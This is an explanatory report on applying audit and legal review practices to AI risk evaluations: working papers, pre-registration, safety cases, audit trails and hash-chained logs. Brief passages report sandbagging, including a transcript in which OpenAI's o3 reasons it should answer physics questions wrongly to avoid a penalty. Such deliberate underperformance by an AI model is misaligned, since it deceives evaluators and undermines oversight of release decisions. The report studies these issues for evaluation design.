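# Legal and compliance review standards in AI risk evaluation: recorded reasoning, audit trails and standards of proof

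## What is being borrowed from legal and compliance review, and why?

An AI risk evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI system could cause serious harm, together with the conclusion someone draws from it. AI companies use these evaluations to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, and sometimes whether to keep training it. Lawyers, financial auditors and compliance reviewers also draw conclusions that other people rely on, and they work under long-standing rules about what they must write down, how they must keep evidence, who may judge it and how much is enough. Researchers, legislators and some AI developers now propose similar rules for AI risk evaluations.

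### From a test result to a release decision

In a typical evaluation, researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They may want to know whether the system can do things such as break into a computer network or help with work on a biological weapon, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Developers run evaluations in-house and also bring in outside groups that specialise in testing models for safety risks, such as METR and Apollo Research.

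A developer compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every model it covers before deployment. For each test, the company chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has reached that level and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation.

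OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as test scores, including evidence about how sound the tests were. Somebody therefore has to weigh the evidence before the decision, and most of the practices borrowed from legal and compliance review concern that weighing.

OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in preparation, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's 2025 framework. That framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)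 while it strengthened safeguards. It also reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework, so the steps above may change.

At the end, the public usually sees a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning about the overall level of risk. Anthropic's chief executive and an officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

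### How a compliance reviewer would go about it

A compliance review assesses whether an organisation does what a stated rule or policy requires. For example, an outside reviewer might check whether, over the past year, OpenAI followed its rule that every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment.

The reviewer fixes the criterion before she looks at the records. She settles which models count as covered, whether a release to a handful of customers counts as deployment, and which version of the test suite applied in March. If she already knew what the company did, she might drift towards the reading under which it did nothing wrong.

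Next she gathers evidence: the list of releases, the dated test logs, the reports that went to the Safety Advisory Group, and the recollections of the people who ran the tests. She keeps working papers that record the procedures, evidence and reasons behind each finding. They include gaps and judgment calls, such as a log she asked for and never got, or her grounds for treating a borderline release as covered. She then reaches a finding on each release, and she must be allowed to answer "cannot determine". Finally, a colleague who took no part in the work reads the papers and checks whether they support the findings. If the colleague cannot see how the evidence supports a finding, the colleague sends it back to her.

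### The four practices

Proposals for AI borrow four things from legal and compliance review. The four have different origins, and a developer could adopt any one without the others.

The courts are the clearest model for recorded reasoning. Judges commonly give written reasons so that a higher court can see how they got from the facts to the result. An equivalent record for an AI evaluation would explain why a given score on a given test led somebody to call a model safe enough, which a table of scores doesn't show.

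The practice of keeping evidence traceable comes from criminal procedure and accounting. Police and forensic laboratories keep a chain of custody, which records who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it, from collection to use. Accountants keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record that lets a later reader trace a finding back to the events and data behind it. In an AI evaluation, an audit trail would let a reader trace a sentence in a system card back to specific test runs on a specific version of the model.

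*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the system at random so that it could compare results with its earlier standard of care. It also logged every case in which a clinician overrode the system, watched for drift, and kept the records an independent checker would need. The second has only the accuracy figure. The paper argues that only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to keep using the system. This is a thought experiment, not empirical evidence, but it seems right that a result is more useful to an outsider who can find out where it came from.

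The most familiar form of independent review is the financial audit, in which outside accountants examine a company's books and report to the people who rely on them. The report gives those people assurance, which is a stated degree of confidence from someone who did not prepare the accounts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear power and aviation also use outside reviewers.

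Courts use a defined standard of proof to decide how strongly the evidence must support a claim before they accept it. Criminal courts in the English tradition require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that the claim be more likely true than not. The side with the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if it falls short. Srivastava and Sah want organisations to set the standard for each decision before they see the evidence, and to set it higher where human safety is at stake. Current frameworks are looser. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and Anthropic, in its recommendations to the industry, calls for "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Both companies describe the kinds of evidence they have in mind, but neither phrase specifies how much evidence is enough.

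### Keeping the rule, and having a good rule

In the example above, the reviewer might find that OpenAI ran every test on time and still not know whether the tests were any good. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance review from adequacy review, which assesses whether the rule or policy is good enough to control the risk. A company can comply perfectly with a weak policy, or breach a strict one in some minor way without making anyone less safe.

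Anthropic's policy contains elements of both. About once a year, the company will commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, a review that Anthropic says will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean report would be evidence of how the company conducts itself, not a finding that Claude is safe. The policy also provides for outside experts to comment publicly on a Risk Report, including on the strength of its reasoning and any key claims they dispute, which is much closer to a review of adequacy. Anthropic commits to this only in certain circumstances, chiefly when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Otherwise, it describes the practice as a goal.

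*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment by the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, while a company combining the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. This is close to an adequacy review, but only of documents, because the scores reflect whether a commitment was present. The paper warns that written commitments may not match what companies do. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

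A separate distinction is whether the reviewer verifies a company's claim or evaluates the system afresh. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts both as parts of an audit. To verify a claimed test score, the reviewer checks the logs and perhaps repeats the runs. To evaluate the system, she chooses what to measure and may design tests that the developer never thought of. Verification is narrower, and even when done perfectly it can miss a danger that the claim did not cover.

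### Why borrow at all?

The general argument starts from an information asymmetry. The people who tested the model know which prompts they used, how many runs they threw away, how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability, and whether the version they tested is the version that went on sale. Customers, governments and rival developers do not know these things, and often neither does the company's own board. System cards are of limited help because, as NPR reports, they can include little detail about how the developer arrived at its results.

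Publishing everything would be unwise because detailed results on weapons-related tasks could help people who want to cause harm, and developers are entitled to keep their trade secrets. Investors face a similar problem when they cannot read a company's ledgers, so a financial auditor reads them and reports back. Supporters of borrowing from legal and compliance review want the same arrangement for safety claims.

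They also object to developers judging their own work. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough run a company that earns money by releasing models. Even an honest team may find the reassuring interpretation easier to believe when it is tired and has a launch date. Anthropic's Risk Reports make more of the reasoning public, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, observes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

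Giving outsiders access narrows the gap but does not close it. In November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each evaluation needs, they may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Some would become embedded evaluators, the industry's term for outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the terms let OpenAI withhold information from Apollo on several grounds and choose which staff Apollo can talk to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but it cites Apollo's own announcement for these terms.) If these terms are typical, a record of what the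 assessor asked for but did not get is nearly as useful to readers as the findings.

### Does the analogy hold?

These methods may not transfer well to AI risk evaluation, because they rely on agreed standards. An auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules, and a lawyer checks an alleged breach against the contract. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts financial audit, which has standardised tools, metrics and expertise, with AI auditing, which has few of these and often lacks decent documentation. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

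This is a problem for the first step, setting the criterion. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A reviewer cannot say whether a company kept such a promise without first deciding what it meant.

The evidence is also unsettled. Experts often disagree about whether tests for dangerous capabilities have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are said to measure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examined a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), identifies the main disputes as construct validity and whether test results carry over to real deployment. Evaluators also worry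 about sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in a test, whereas the entries in an account book stay the same when an auditor inspects them.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) analyses the New York court system's rules, policies and guidelines on lawyers' use of AI tools. These documents repeatedly call for error rates and independent testing that do not exist. Where institutions could not find such evidence, they relied on process instead: compulsory training, checklists, duties to review and approval workflows. Lawyers' research tools are very different from dangerous capabilities, but an AI company could easily make the same substitution and might end up with flawless records of a test that measured the wrong thing.

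The borrowed practices still have some use. A reviewer who must write down how she read a vague promise makes the vagueness visible and lets others object to her reading. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's view that auditing is partly a process of making things auditable, which suggests that auditing should begin before the criteria are settled. Still, a financial auditor does more than reveal a disagreement about criteria, and the disagreement has to be settled by other means.

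### An invented case

Suppose a developer claims in a system card that its new model succeeds at a class of dangerous tasks in fewer than 1% of attempts. As evidence, the developer reports 0 successes in 300 attempts. Later sections cover what the developer must record about those attempts, what an outsider must be able to trace, what the result can prove, and who must review it before anyone relies on the claim.

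## What must an evaluator write down so that someone else can check the reasoning?

The developer in the invented case has published a claim (fewer than 1%) and a result (0 successes in 300 attempts), but nobody outside the company can check how it got from the result to the claim. Financial auditors face the same problem when they sign off accounts, and their profession has a test for how much they must write down.

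### The reader who was not there

*ISA (Ireland) 230 (Updated October 2023), Audit Documentation* (IAASA, 2023), the Irish edition of the international standard, requires working papers that enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand what the auditor did, what the results were, and which significant judgments led to the conclusions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to supervise the auditors of listed companies, applies nearly the same test in *AS 1215*. That standard also requires that the reader be able to find out who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

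In a 2004 appendix explaining *AS 1215*, the PCAOB traces the test to government auditing, where experienced auditors had long reviewed audits they took no part in. Some commenters on the proposal said that only a senior partner could follow all the work. The Board settled on someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry. An equivalent reader for an AI evaluation is harder to find. Following an evaluation of whether a model helps with biological weapons requires knowing how testers draw out a language model's abilities and a fair amount of virology, so in practice it may take two readers.

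Both standards require much more than a list of procedures. The auditor must record which items she tested in enough detail for someone else to pull the same ones, such as every 40th invoice in a journal from number 452 onwards. If she found information that contradicts her final conclusion on a significant issue, the PCAOB requires her to keep it in the file with a record of what she did about it. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. The auditor can use an oral explanation to clarify the written record, but not to replace a missing one.

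IAASA warns that documentation is likely to be less accurate if the auditor prepares it after the work is over. The PCAOB gives auditors 14 days from the release of a report to archive the complete file (the 2004 version of its standard allowed 45) and requires them to keep it for seven years. After the archive date, they may not delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason, so a later reader can tell the original reasoning from anything added afterwards.

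American courts are stricter with federal agencies. When someone challenges an agency's decision, judges generally assess it on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot defend it with better ones later. In a good judgment, the court also explains to the losing side why its argument failed. Auditors don't have to do this in their working papers, which stay private. An AI evaluator could sensibly combine these practices by keeping a private file that a competent stranger can follow and publishing a reply to the best argument against the conclusion.

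The PCAOB told commenters in 2004 that auditors need not record every conversation or interim conclusion. Auditors may also leave out information that at first seemed contradictory, if it turned out to be wrong and they resolved the matter properly. This is reasonable for financial accounts, but an AI evaluator should be wary of copying it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task and the team then blames a faulty test set-up. The team could treat the run as a resolved inconsistency and leave it out, although it is the run an outsider would most like to see. Evaluators should therefore keep records of early runs, though they can probably discard their early opinions.

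### What the proposals for AI ask for

Brundage and colleagues want another auditor or an oversight body to be able to reproduce the approach and verify the results, not just understand them. The file must therefore include the procedures, the evidence, the criteria and the reasoning behind key judgments, although auditors may withhold techniques unique to them.

The report based on this file should state its scope, including anything the auditor left out and why, such as the company refusing access. It should give the auditor's conclusions and reservations, the reasoning for each conclusion, and recommendations for fixing any problems. It should also state which of four AI Assurance Levels it provides. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, she could rule out serious deception by the company. The company may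 correct factual errors in a draft and object to its findings. The auditor documents those responses and, where appropriate, includes them in the final record so that readers can see how she dealt with them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The criteria were developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer explains what threat the test bears on and gives a sample question. It identifies the model version, the safeguards that were switched on, and the prompts and tools that testers used to draw out the model's ability. It reports the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty, and the scores of human experts or a reason for not having any. It also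 states what it concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

Most of these criteria have a minimum level and a level for full credit. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

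In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist, which they had helped to write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they took the best example of each practice from any of the three reports, 16 of 23 criteria were met at least in part, including eight in full. Individual tests scored much lower. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's ability, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached the opposite conclusion.

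These judgments are partly subjective, though two analysts scored most of the tests independently and the companies had a chance to object. The reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the study provides a baseline for three of the more open developers but can't show whether the standard has changed anything. The models are also now several generations old.

The details of how a test was run can change the conclusion a reader should draw from the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a multiple-choice format with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI did name the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But a reader who saw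 only the two equal scores would have wrongly concluded that there had been no progress between the models.

A full report can still describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for collecting published evaluation results and scoring how complete they are, gives the same warning and adds that some information exists only in internal process records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests a similar gap between reporting and testing. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave eight of nine developers a better grade for sharing information than for assessing risk, and gave the ninth, Meta, a D+ for both. Grades in different categories may not be strictly comparable, but it would be unsurprising if companies found it easier to describe their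 tests than to do them well.

### Deciding in advance what would count

The most serious omission seems to be a statement of what would change the evaluator's mind. A team that has seen its results can nearly always find an interpretation under which the model is fine, and may sincerely believe it. Scientists guard against this with pre-registration, in which they file a dated statement of their questions, measurements and success criteria before the results are in. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration for audits, so that readers can tell a real test of a claim from an explanation that came later.

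OpenAI picks indicative thresholds in advance, but outsiders gain little from a threshold that only the company has seen. To earn full credit from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer must state its thresholds publicly or lodge them with a credible third party. In their sample wording, a hypothetical developer writes to the British and American government institutes before testing and lists five conditions. One is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. Another is that a red team, a group that deliberately attacks the system, gets past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. If the model meets any three conditions, the developer will move it to a higher risk tier. Anyone with the letter and the results can then check the decision by counting the conditions met. The developer may still change its interpretation in light of new information, provided it acknowledges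 the change.

Pre-registration has limits. A developer can register easy criteria and meet them honestly. STREAM, read literally, gives full credit to a report that states *whether* the developer registered its criteria, so a report that says the developer did not might still get full credit. Some of the most useful testing also cannot be pre-registered, because nobody can write success criteria for a danger they have not thought of. Brundage and colleagues want loosely structured red-teaming to continue because it finds failures that nobody predicted. The sensible course is to label each result in the record as a registered test or a discovery, and to be more cautious about drawing reassurance from the discoveries.

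### Writing out the argument

Registration fixes the test, but someone still has to explain why passing it means the model is safe enough. A safety case is the most developed way to do this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and builds on a structure of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

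The developer in the invented case has published evidence and a claim but left out the argument connecting them. That argument would be roughly that the 300 attempts resemble what a malicious user would try, that the testers worked at least as hard as that user would to get the model to succeed, and that a model with a true success rate of 1% or more would probably have succeeded at least once. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the 300 attempts alone do not establish the first two.

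Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families, which may overlap. In the invented case, the 300 attempts are empirical evidence. Mechanistic evidence would come from looking inside the model for signs of the relevant skill. Comparative evidence might come from setting the model's results beside those of an older model or a human novice, and expert-driven evidence might be a specialist's opinion of the transcripts. Formal methods use mathematical proof. A proof could perhaps show that a software lock keeps the model off a network, but it is hard to see how one could show that a large model lacks a skill. Operational or field data come from real use, so the developer will have little before release. Model-based evidence might come from a simulation of how an attack would unfold.

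The developer's claim rests on only one of the seven families of evidence. It could still be well supported, since one strong test may be better evidence than seven weak ones. But the list quickly shows what kind of support is missing and whether two pieces of evidence would fail for the same reason. For example, if the testers wrote poor prompts, the expert who reads the transcripts will see only the poor performance those prompts produced.

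A good safety case also records reasons for doubt, which safety engineers sometimes call defeaters. A defeater can cast doubt on the claim itself (another team got the model to succeed), the evidence (the grader missed a success) or the argument (real attackers would not behave like the testers). The author records each defeater with a response, or leaves it open if there is no good response. This is much like the auditor's duty to keep contradictory information, except that a defeater can be a possibility nobody has observed. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case mostly debated doubts about the argument.

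An evaluator's records go out of date when the system changes. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems, which developers retrain, update and connect to new tools. For each claim about an AI system, the evaluator should therefore record the version and conditions it covers, and the changes that would require a new review.

### "We found no dangerous capability", rewritten

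This sentence gives no version, conditions or limits. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, attach an inventory of their safety claims. For each claim, they would state the scope, the uncertainties and the materials a reader needs to evaluate it. The table below does this for the invented case and adds the lines that auditors would expect and STREAM calls for.

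| Line | Entry in the working paper | Who asks for something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With its filters off, the model succeeds at this class of tasks in fewer than 1% of attempts. | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Threat | A novice could use this ability to do harm that now takes a trained specialist. | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Rule set in advance | On 2 March, before testing, the team lodged its rule with an outside evaluator. An attempt succeeds if the model finishes every step unaided. A single success blocks the claim. | Brundage and colleagues |
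| System | The team tested version B with filters off. The version on sale has filters on and two more weeks of training. | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Procedure | 30 tasks, ten attempts at each, a two-hour limit, web search available. | IAASA |
| Effort | Two engineers spent four days improving the prompts. They did not retrain the model for the tasks. | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Result | 0 successes in 300 attempts. An automated grader marked them all. A specialist re-marked 60 and agreed every time. | McCaslin and colleagues |
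| Contrary evidence | One of 20 pilot attempts succeeded. The team found that it had left the answer in a file the model could open. It removed the file and then began the 300 attempts. | PCAOB, in part |
| Disagreement | One engineer thinks four days on prompts was too little. The team leader disagrees, because the last two days brought no improvement. The engineer has not changed her mind. | PCAOB |
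| Reasoning | A model with a success rate of 1% or more would probably have succeeded at least once. The team assumes that two more weeks of training made no difference, and has not tested this. | Brundage and colleagues |
| Not covered | Users who retrain the model, and specialists who work alongside it. | Brundage and colleagues |
| Sign-off | Names of the tester and the reviewer, with dates. | PCAOB |

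The claim is now much narrower, and its weakest point is easy to find. The developer made a public claim about its new model but tested version B, which had two weeks less training. The extra training may well have changed nothing relevant, but someone who had only the system card would not have known to ask about it.

On the PCAOB's reasoning, an auditor could probably leave out the pilot success, because the team found an innocent explanation and resolved the issue. Keeping it in the record does the developer little harm if the explanation is right. But if the logs show that the model never opened the file, the explanation is wrong, and the model did what the developer says it almost never does.

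Recording this lets a reviewer dispute a particular line, such as the four days, instead of trusting or distrusting the company as a whole, though it doesn't improve the test itself.

### When the record can be used against its author

Suppose the developer releases the model and someone uses it to cause serious harm. A victim sues, obtains the working paper through the court, and reads the engineer's disagreement aloud. Staff who foresee this have a reason to write something blander or settle the matter by phone. The main objection to demanding fuller records is that staff may respond by keeping worse ones.

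A company can also route the work through its lawyers. Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer if their purpose was to get legal advice, and American law gives some further protection to material that a party prepares for litigation. Privilege does not normally cover the underlying facts, so emailing the result of 0 successes in 300 to counsel does not make it secret. But privilege may well cover the engineer's doubts if she sets them out for a lawyer who needs them to advise the company. A company can lose privilege by showing a document to outsiders, so one that relies on it has a reason to keep its frankest analysis from independent evaluators.

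The history of the American audit standard offers some evidence of how large this effect is, though not quite the kind the objection needs. In November 2003 the PCAOB proposed a rule borrowed from California law, under which an auditor who had no record of a piece of work would be presumed not to have done it unless she proved otherwise. Commenters objected in several of the 38 letters on the proposal. They feared that courts and other regulators would use the presumption against auditors, and they argued that it would be impossible to rebut if oral explanations did not count. The PCAOB dropped the presumption but still required auditors to document their work and, where a record was missing, to produce persuasive evidence beyond their own word.

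The letters show that auditors worried about how a court would judge their files, but not that anyone wrote less as a result. This particular worry was about missing records, so it would push an auditor to write more. The gaps that Reed and colleagues found in developers' reports are also ambiguous. Lawyers may have advised against stating what would overturn a conclusion, or staff may have been short of time, since developers produce these reports on tight commercial schedules. Neither source measures what people leave out for fear of being sued.

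One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues would offer it to auditors, who might otherwise fear being sued by a company whose share price fell after a bad report, and to good-faith researchers, who risk losing their accounts. They would have to disclose problems responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. This would help outside evaluators write candidly, but it would not protect engineers inside the company. Lawmakers could extend the protection to internal safety records, but victims might then lose the best evidence of what the company knew. Brundage and colleagues are wary of any arrangement in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

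Under the same proposal, tiered disclosure would give the full audit report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a claim's weight depend on who can inspect the materials behind it. The claim has full force if its authors publish those materials, and somewhat qualified force if only a confidential panel can inspect them. If nobody outside can inspect them, the authors may mention the claim as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

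They argue that even the best current disclosure falls short of this. In April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.

The rule against citing withheld reasoning as grounds for release is meant for dangerous information, but it would also work rather well against the abuse of legal privilege. A developer could keep its reasoning with its lawyers, but could not then use it to justify release. The tiers offer less protection in a lawsuit, because a court can usually order a company to hand over a document that is merely confidential.

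The remaining option is a duty to record, which is the approach auditing takes. If a missing entry is itself a breach, staff can no longer protect themselves by discussing a problem by phone instead of in writing. They could still comply with a bland sentence, so the duty works best when it specifically requires them to record contrary results, unresolved disagreements and requests that the company refused. It is harder to be vague in a box marked "disagreement" than in a general summary. The auditors' exemption for preliminary thinking is also useful here, provided that it covers opinions and not test runs. An engineer could then discuss tentative views without creating evidence, and would have to sign only the objection she still held at the end.

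## How is a finding traced back to the test that produced it?

In the invented case, the team attributes its one pilot success to an answer file that the model could open. To check this, a reviewer needs the log of what the model did in that attempt. A good audit trail lets her trace any statement in the report to records like this. Verma and colleagues treat this kind of traceability as part of what makes an AI system auditable.

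### Working back from the sentence

A reviewer who reads "fewer than 1% of attempts" in the system card should be able to find the final number behind it, 0 in 300, and the data and calculation that produced that number. Otherwise she cannot tell whether the claim rests on this test or another one, or whether an editor dropped a caveat. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate ordinary benchmark scores as moderately reproducible, because researchers often release the questions, but they rate the reproducibility of safety conclusions in developers' reports as "near zero". These ratings are their own judgment, not a count.

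The final number needs to be accompanied by a list of every run the team started, with a reason for each exclusion. The developer started 320 attempts, counting the pilot, and a reader who knows only about the 300 cannot judge whether the team was right to leave out the other 20. Some exclusions are proper. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks), describes a major bug in the software that connected one agent to its test. The researchers found the bug after finishing the evaluations and removed that agent's results. Because they disclosed this, readers can decide whether they agree with the removal.

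The next items to record are the scoring code and any human judgments. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect cases of incorrect grading. One scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an overly strict marking rule on another benchmark led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5. In a test for dangerous abilities, such errors make a model look safer than it is. The log should therefore include what the grader saw, the marking rules and each decision. In the invented case, it should also identify the 60 attempts that the specialist re-marked and record whether she had already seen the automated grader's verdicts, because her agreement would then be weaker evidence.

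Reviewers need full transcripts to find out why an attempt failed. The model may have lacked the skill, refused the task, or been unable to get a tool to work, and all three can produce the same score of zero. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool errors caused more than half of the failures in some tests, and that evaluators have scored refusals as failures. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. If most of the developer's 300 attempts ended in refusals, the result is weak evidence of what the model could do for a user who bypassed the refusals.

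Kirgis and colleagues used language models to read the logs of 13 models on an airline customer-service test and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as instructions that contradicted the answer key. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model could complete five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was likely because the search began with tasks that nearly every model failed, but the researchers also checked the flagged tasks by hand. Using language models to read logs introduces a new source of error, and the researchers recommend validating such readings against human judgments.

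The trail must also include the prompts and tools given to the model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this can be difficult because the test, the surrounding software and the company that supplies the model may each provide some of the instructions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends recording the exact wording of prompts and marking rules, and the version of any model used as a judge, since small changes in wording may substantially affect safety judgments.

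Finally, the reviewer needs the model version, its settings and the state of its safeguards. If she doesn't know whether the filters were on, she can't tell whether a result of zero comes from the model or the filters. Settings matter because a model's replies are partly random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the same model could refuse a harmful request on one run and comply on another, and that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The developer's ten attempts at each task reduce this problem, but a reviewer still needs to know how much randomness the team allowed in order to repeat them.

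*RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse biology research questions, shows that much of this is feasible. It froze its prompts before testing, with an automatic check for later changes. It also gave each prompt an identifier computed from its source and category, and fixed the version of the marking rules. Each row of results holds the prompt, model, trial number, random seed, full response and level of agreement between the judges. Guidance for other evaluators is still new. When NIST, the American standards agency, called for comments on its draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". An international measurement network, NAAIMES (2026), has since issued a best-practice document that covers running evaluations and tracking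 their results.

### Has anyone changed the record?

A reviewer who has the whole trail may still wonder whether it is the original. For physical evidence, investigators rely on the chain of custody. Digital evidence is harder to protect because people can copy or alter a file without leaving a visible trace. Vela and Pellicer (2026) report in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that digital forensics researchers agree that documentation alone cannot guarantee that such evidence is intact.

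The usual remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it, so changing one record changes the fingerprints of all later records.

A toy version is simple enough to calculate by hand. The fingerprint starts at 10. For each attempt, the team multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the attempt's number, adds 17 if the attempt succeeded, and keeps the last two digits of the result. In this example, the team logs four pilot attempts, of which only the second succeeds, and someone later changes that success to a failure.

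| Attempt | Original record | Original fingerprint | Altered record | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 31 | Failure | 31 |
| 2 | Success | 12 | Failure | 95 |
| 3 | Failure | 39 | Failure | 88 |
| 4 | Failure | 21 | Failure | 68 |

If the team gave the last fingerprint, 21, to an outside evaluator on the day of the test, she can recalculate the chain, get 68 and conclude that someone has changed the log. The outside copy is essential. A team that held the only copy could alter the record, recalculate every fingerprint and save the new set. (Two digits could also match by luck. SHA-256, the formula that Vela and Pellicer use, produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files match.)

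Now suppose the team turned logging off for the second attempt and numbered the other three from 1 to 3. The fingerprints would be 31, 95 and 88, all of them correct. The evaluator would receive 88, which would pass every later check, because a hash chain can only reveal changes to records that were made. To find a missing attempt, she would need a separate source, such as the model server's own count of requests or the bill for computing time. She could also compare the number of attempts logged with the number planned, if a plan had been lodged in advance.

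Vela and Pellicer describe four levels of protection. The weakest is a plain log of who opened the evidence. A hash chain makes alterations detectable, but doesn't identify who made them. Digital signatures add responsibility, because the signer uses a secret key that only she should hold, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. The strongest is a distributed ledger, in which several parties hold the register so that no single custodian can rewrite it. Vela and Pellicer chose a hash chain without signatures for their own system because it was simpler to run, and they note that many ledger proposals are never used outside the laboratory.

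An append-only log works similarly to a ledger but is simpler. Its operator can add entries but not change or remove old ones, and outsiders who keep earlier copies can check that the old entries are intact. A signed, permanent entry can still be false if the person who made it lied.

### Tests in attested hardware

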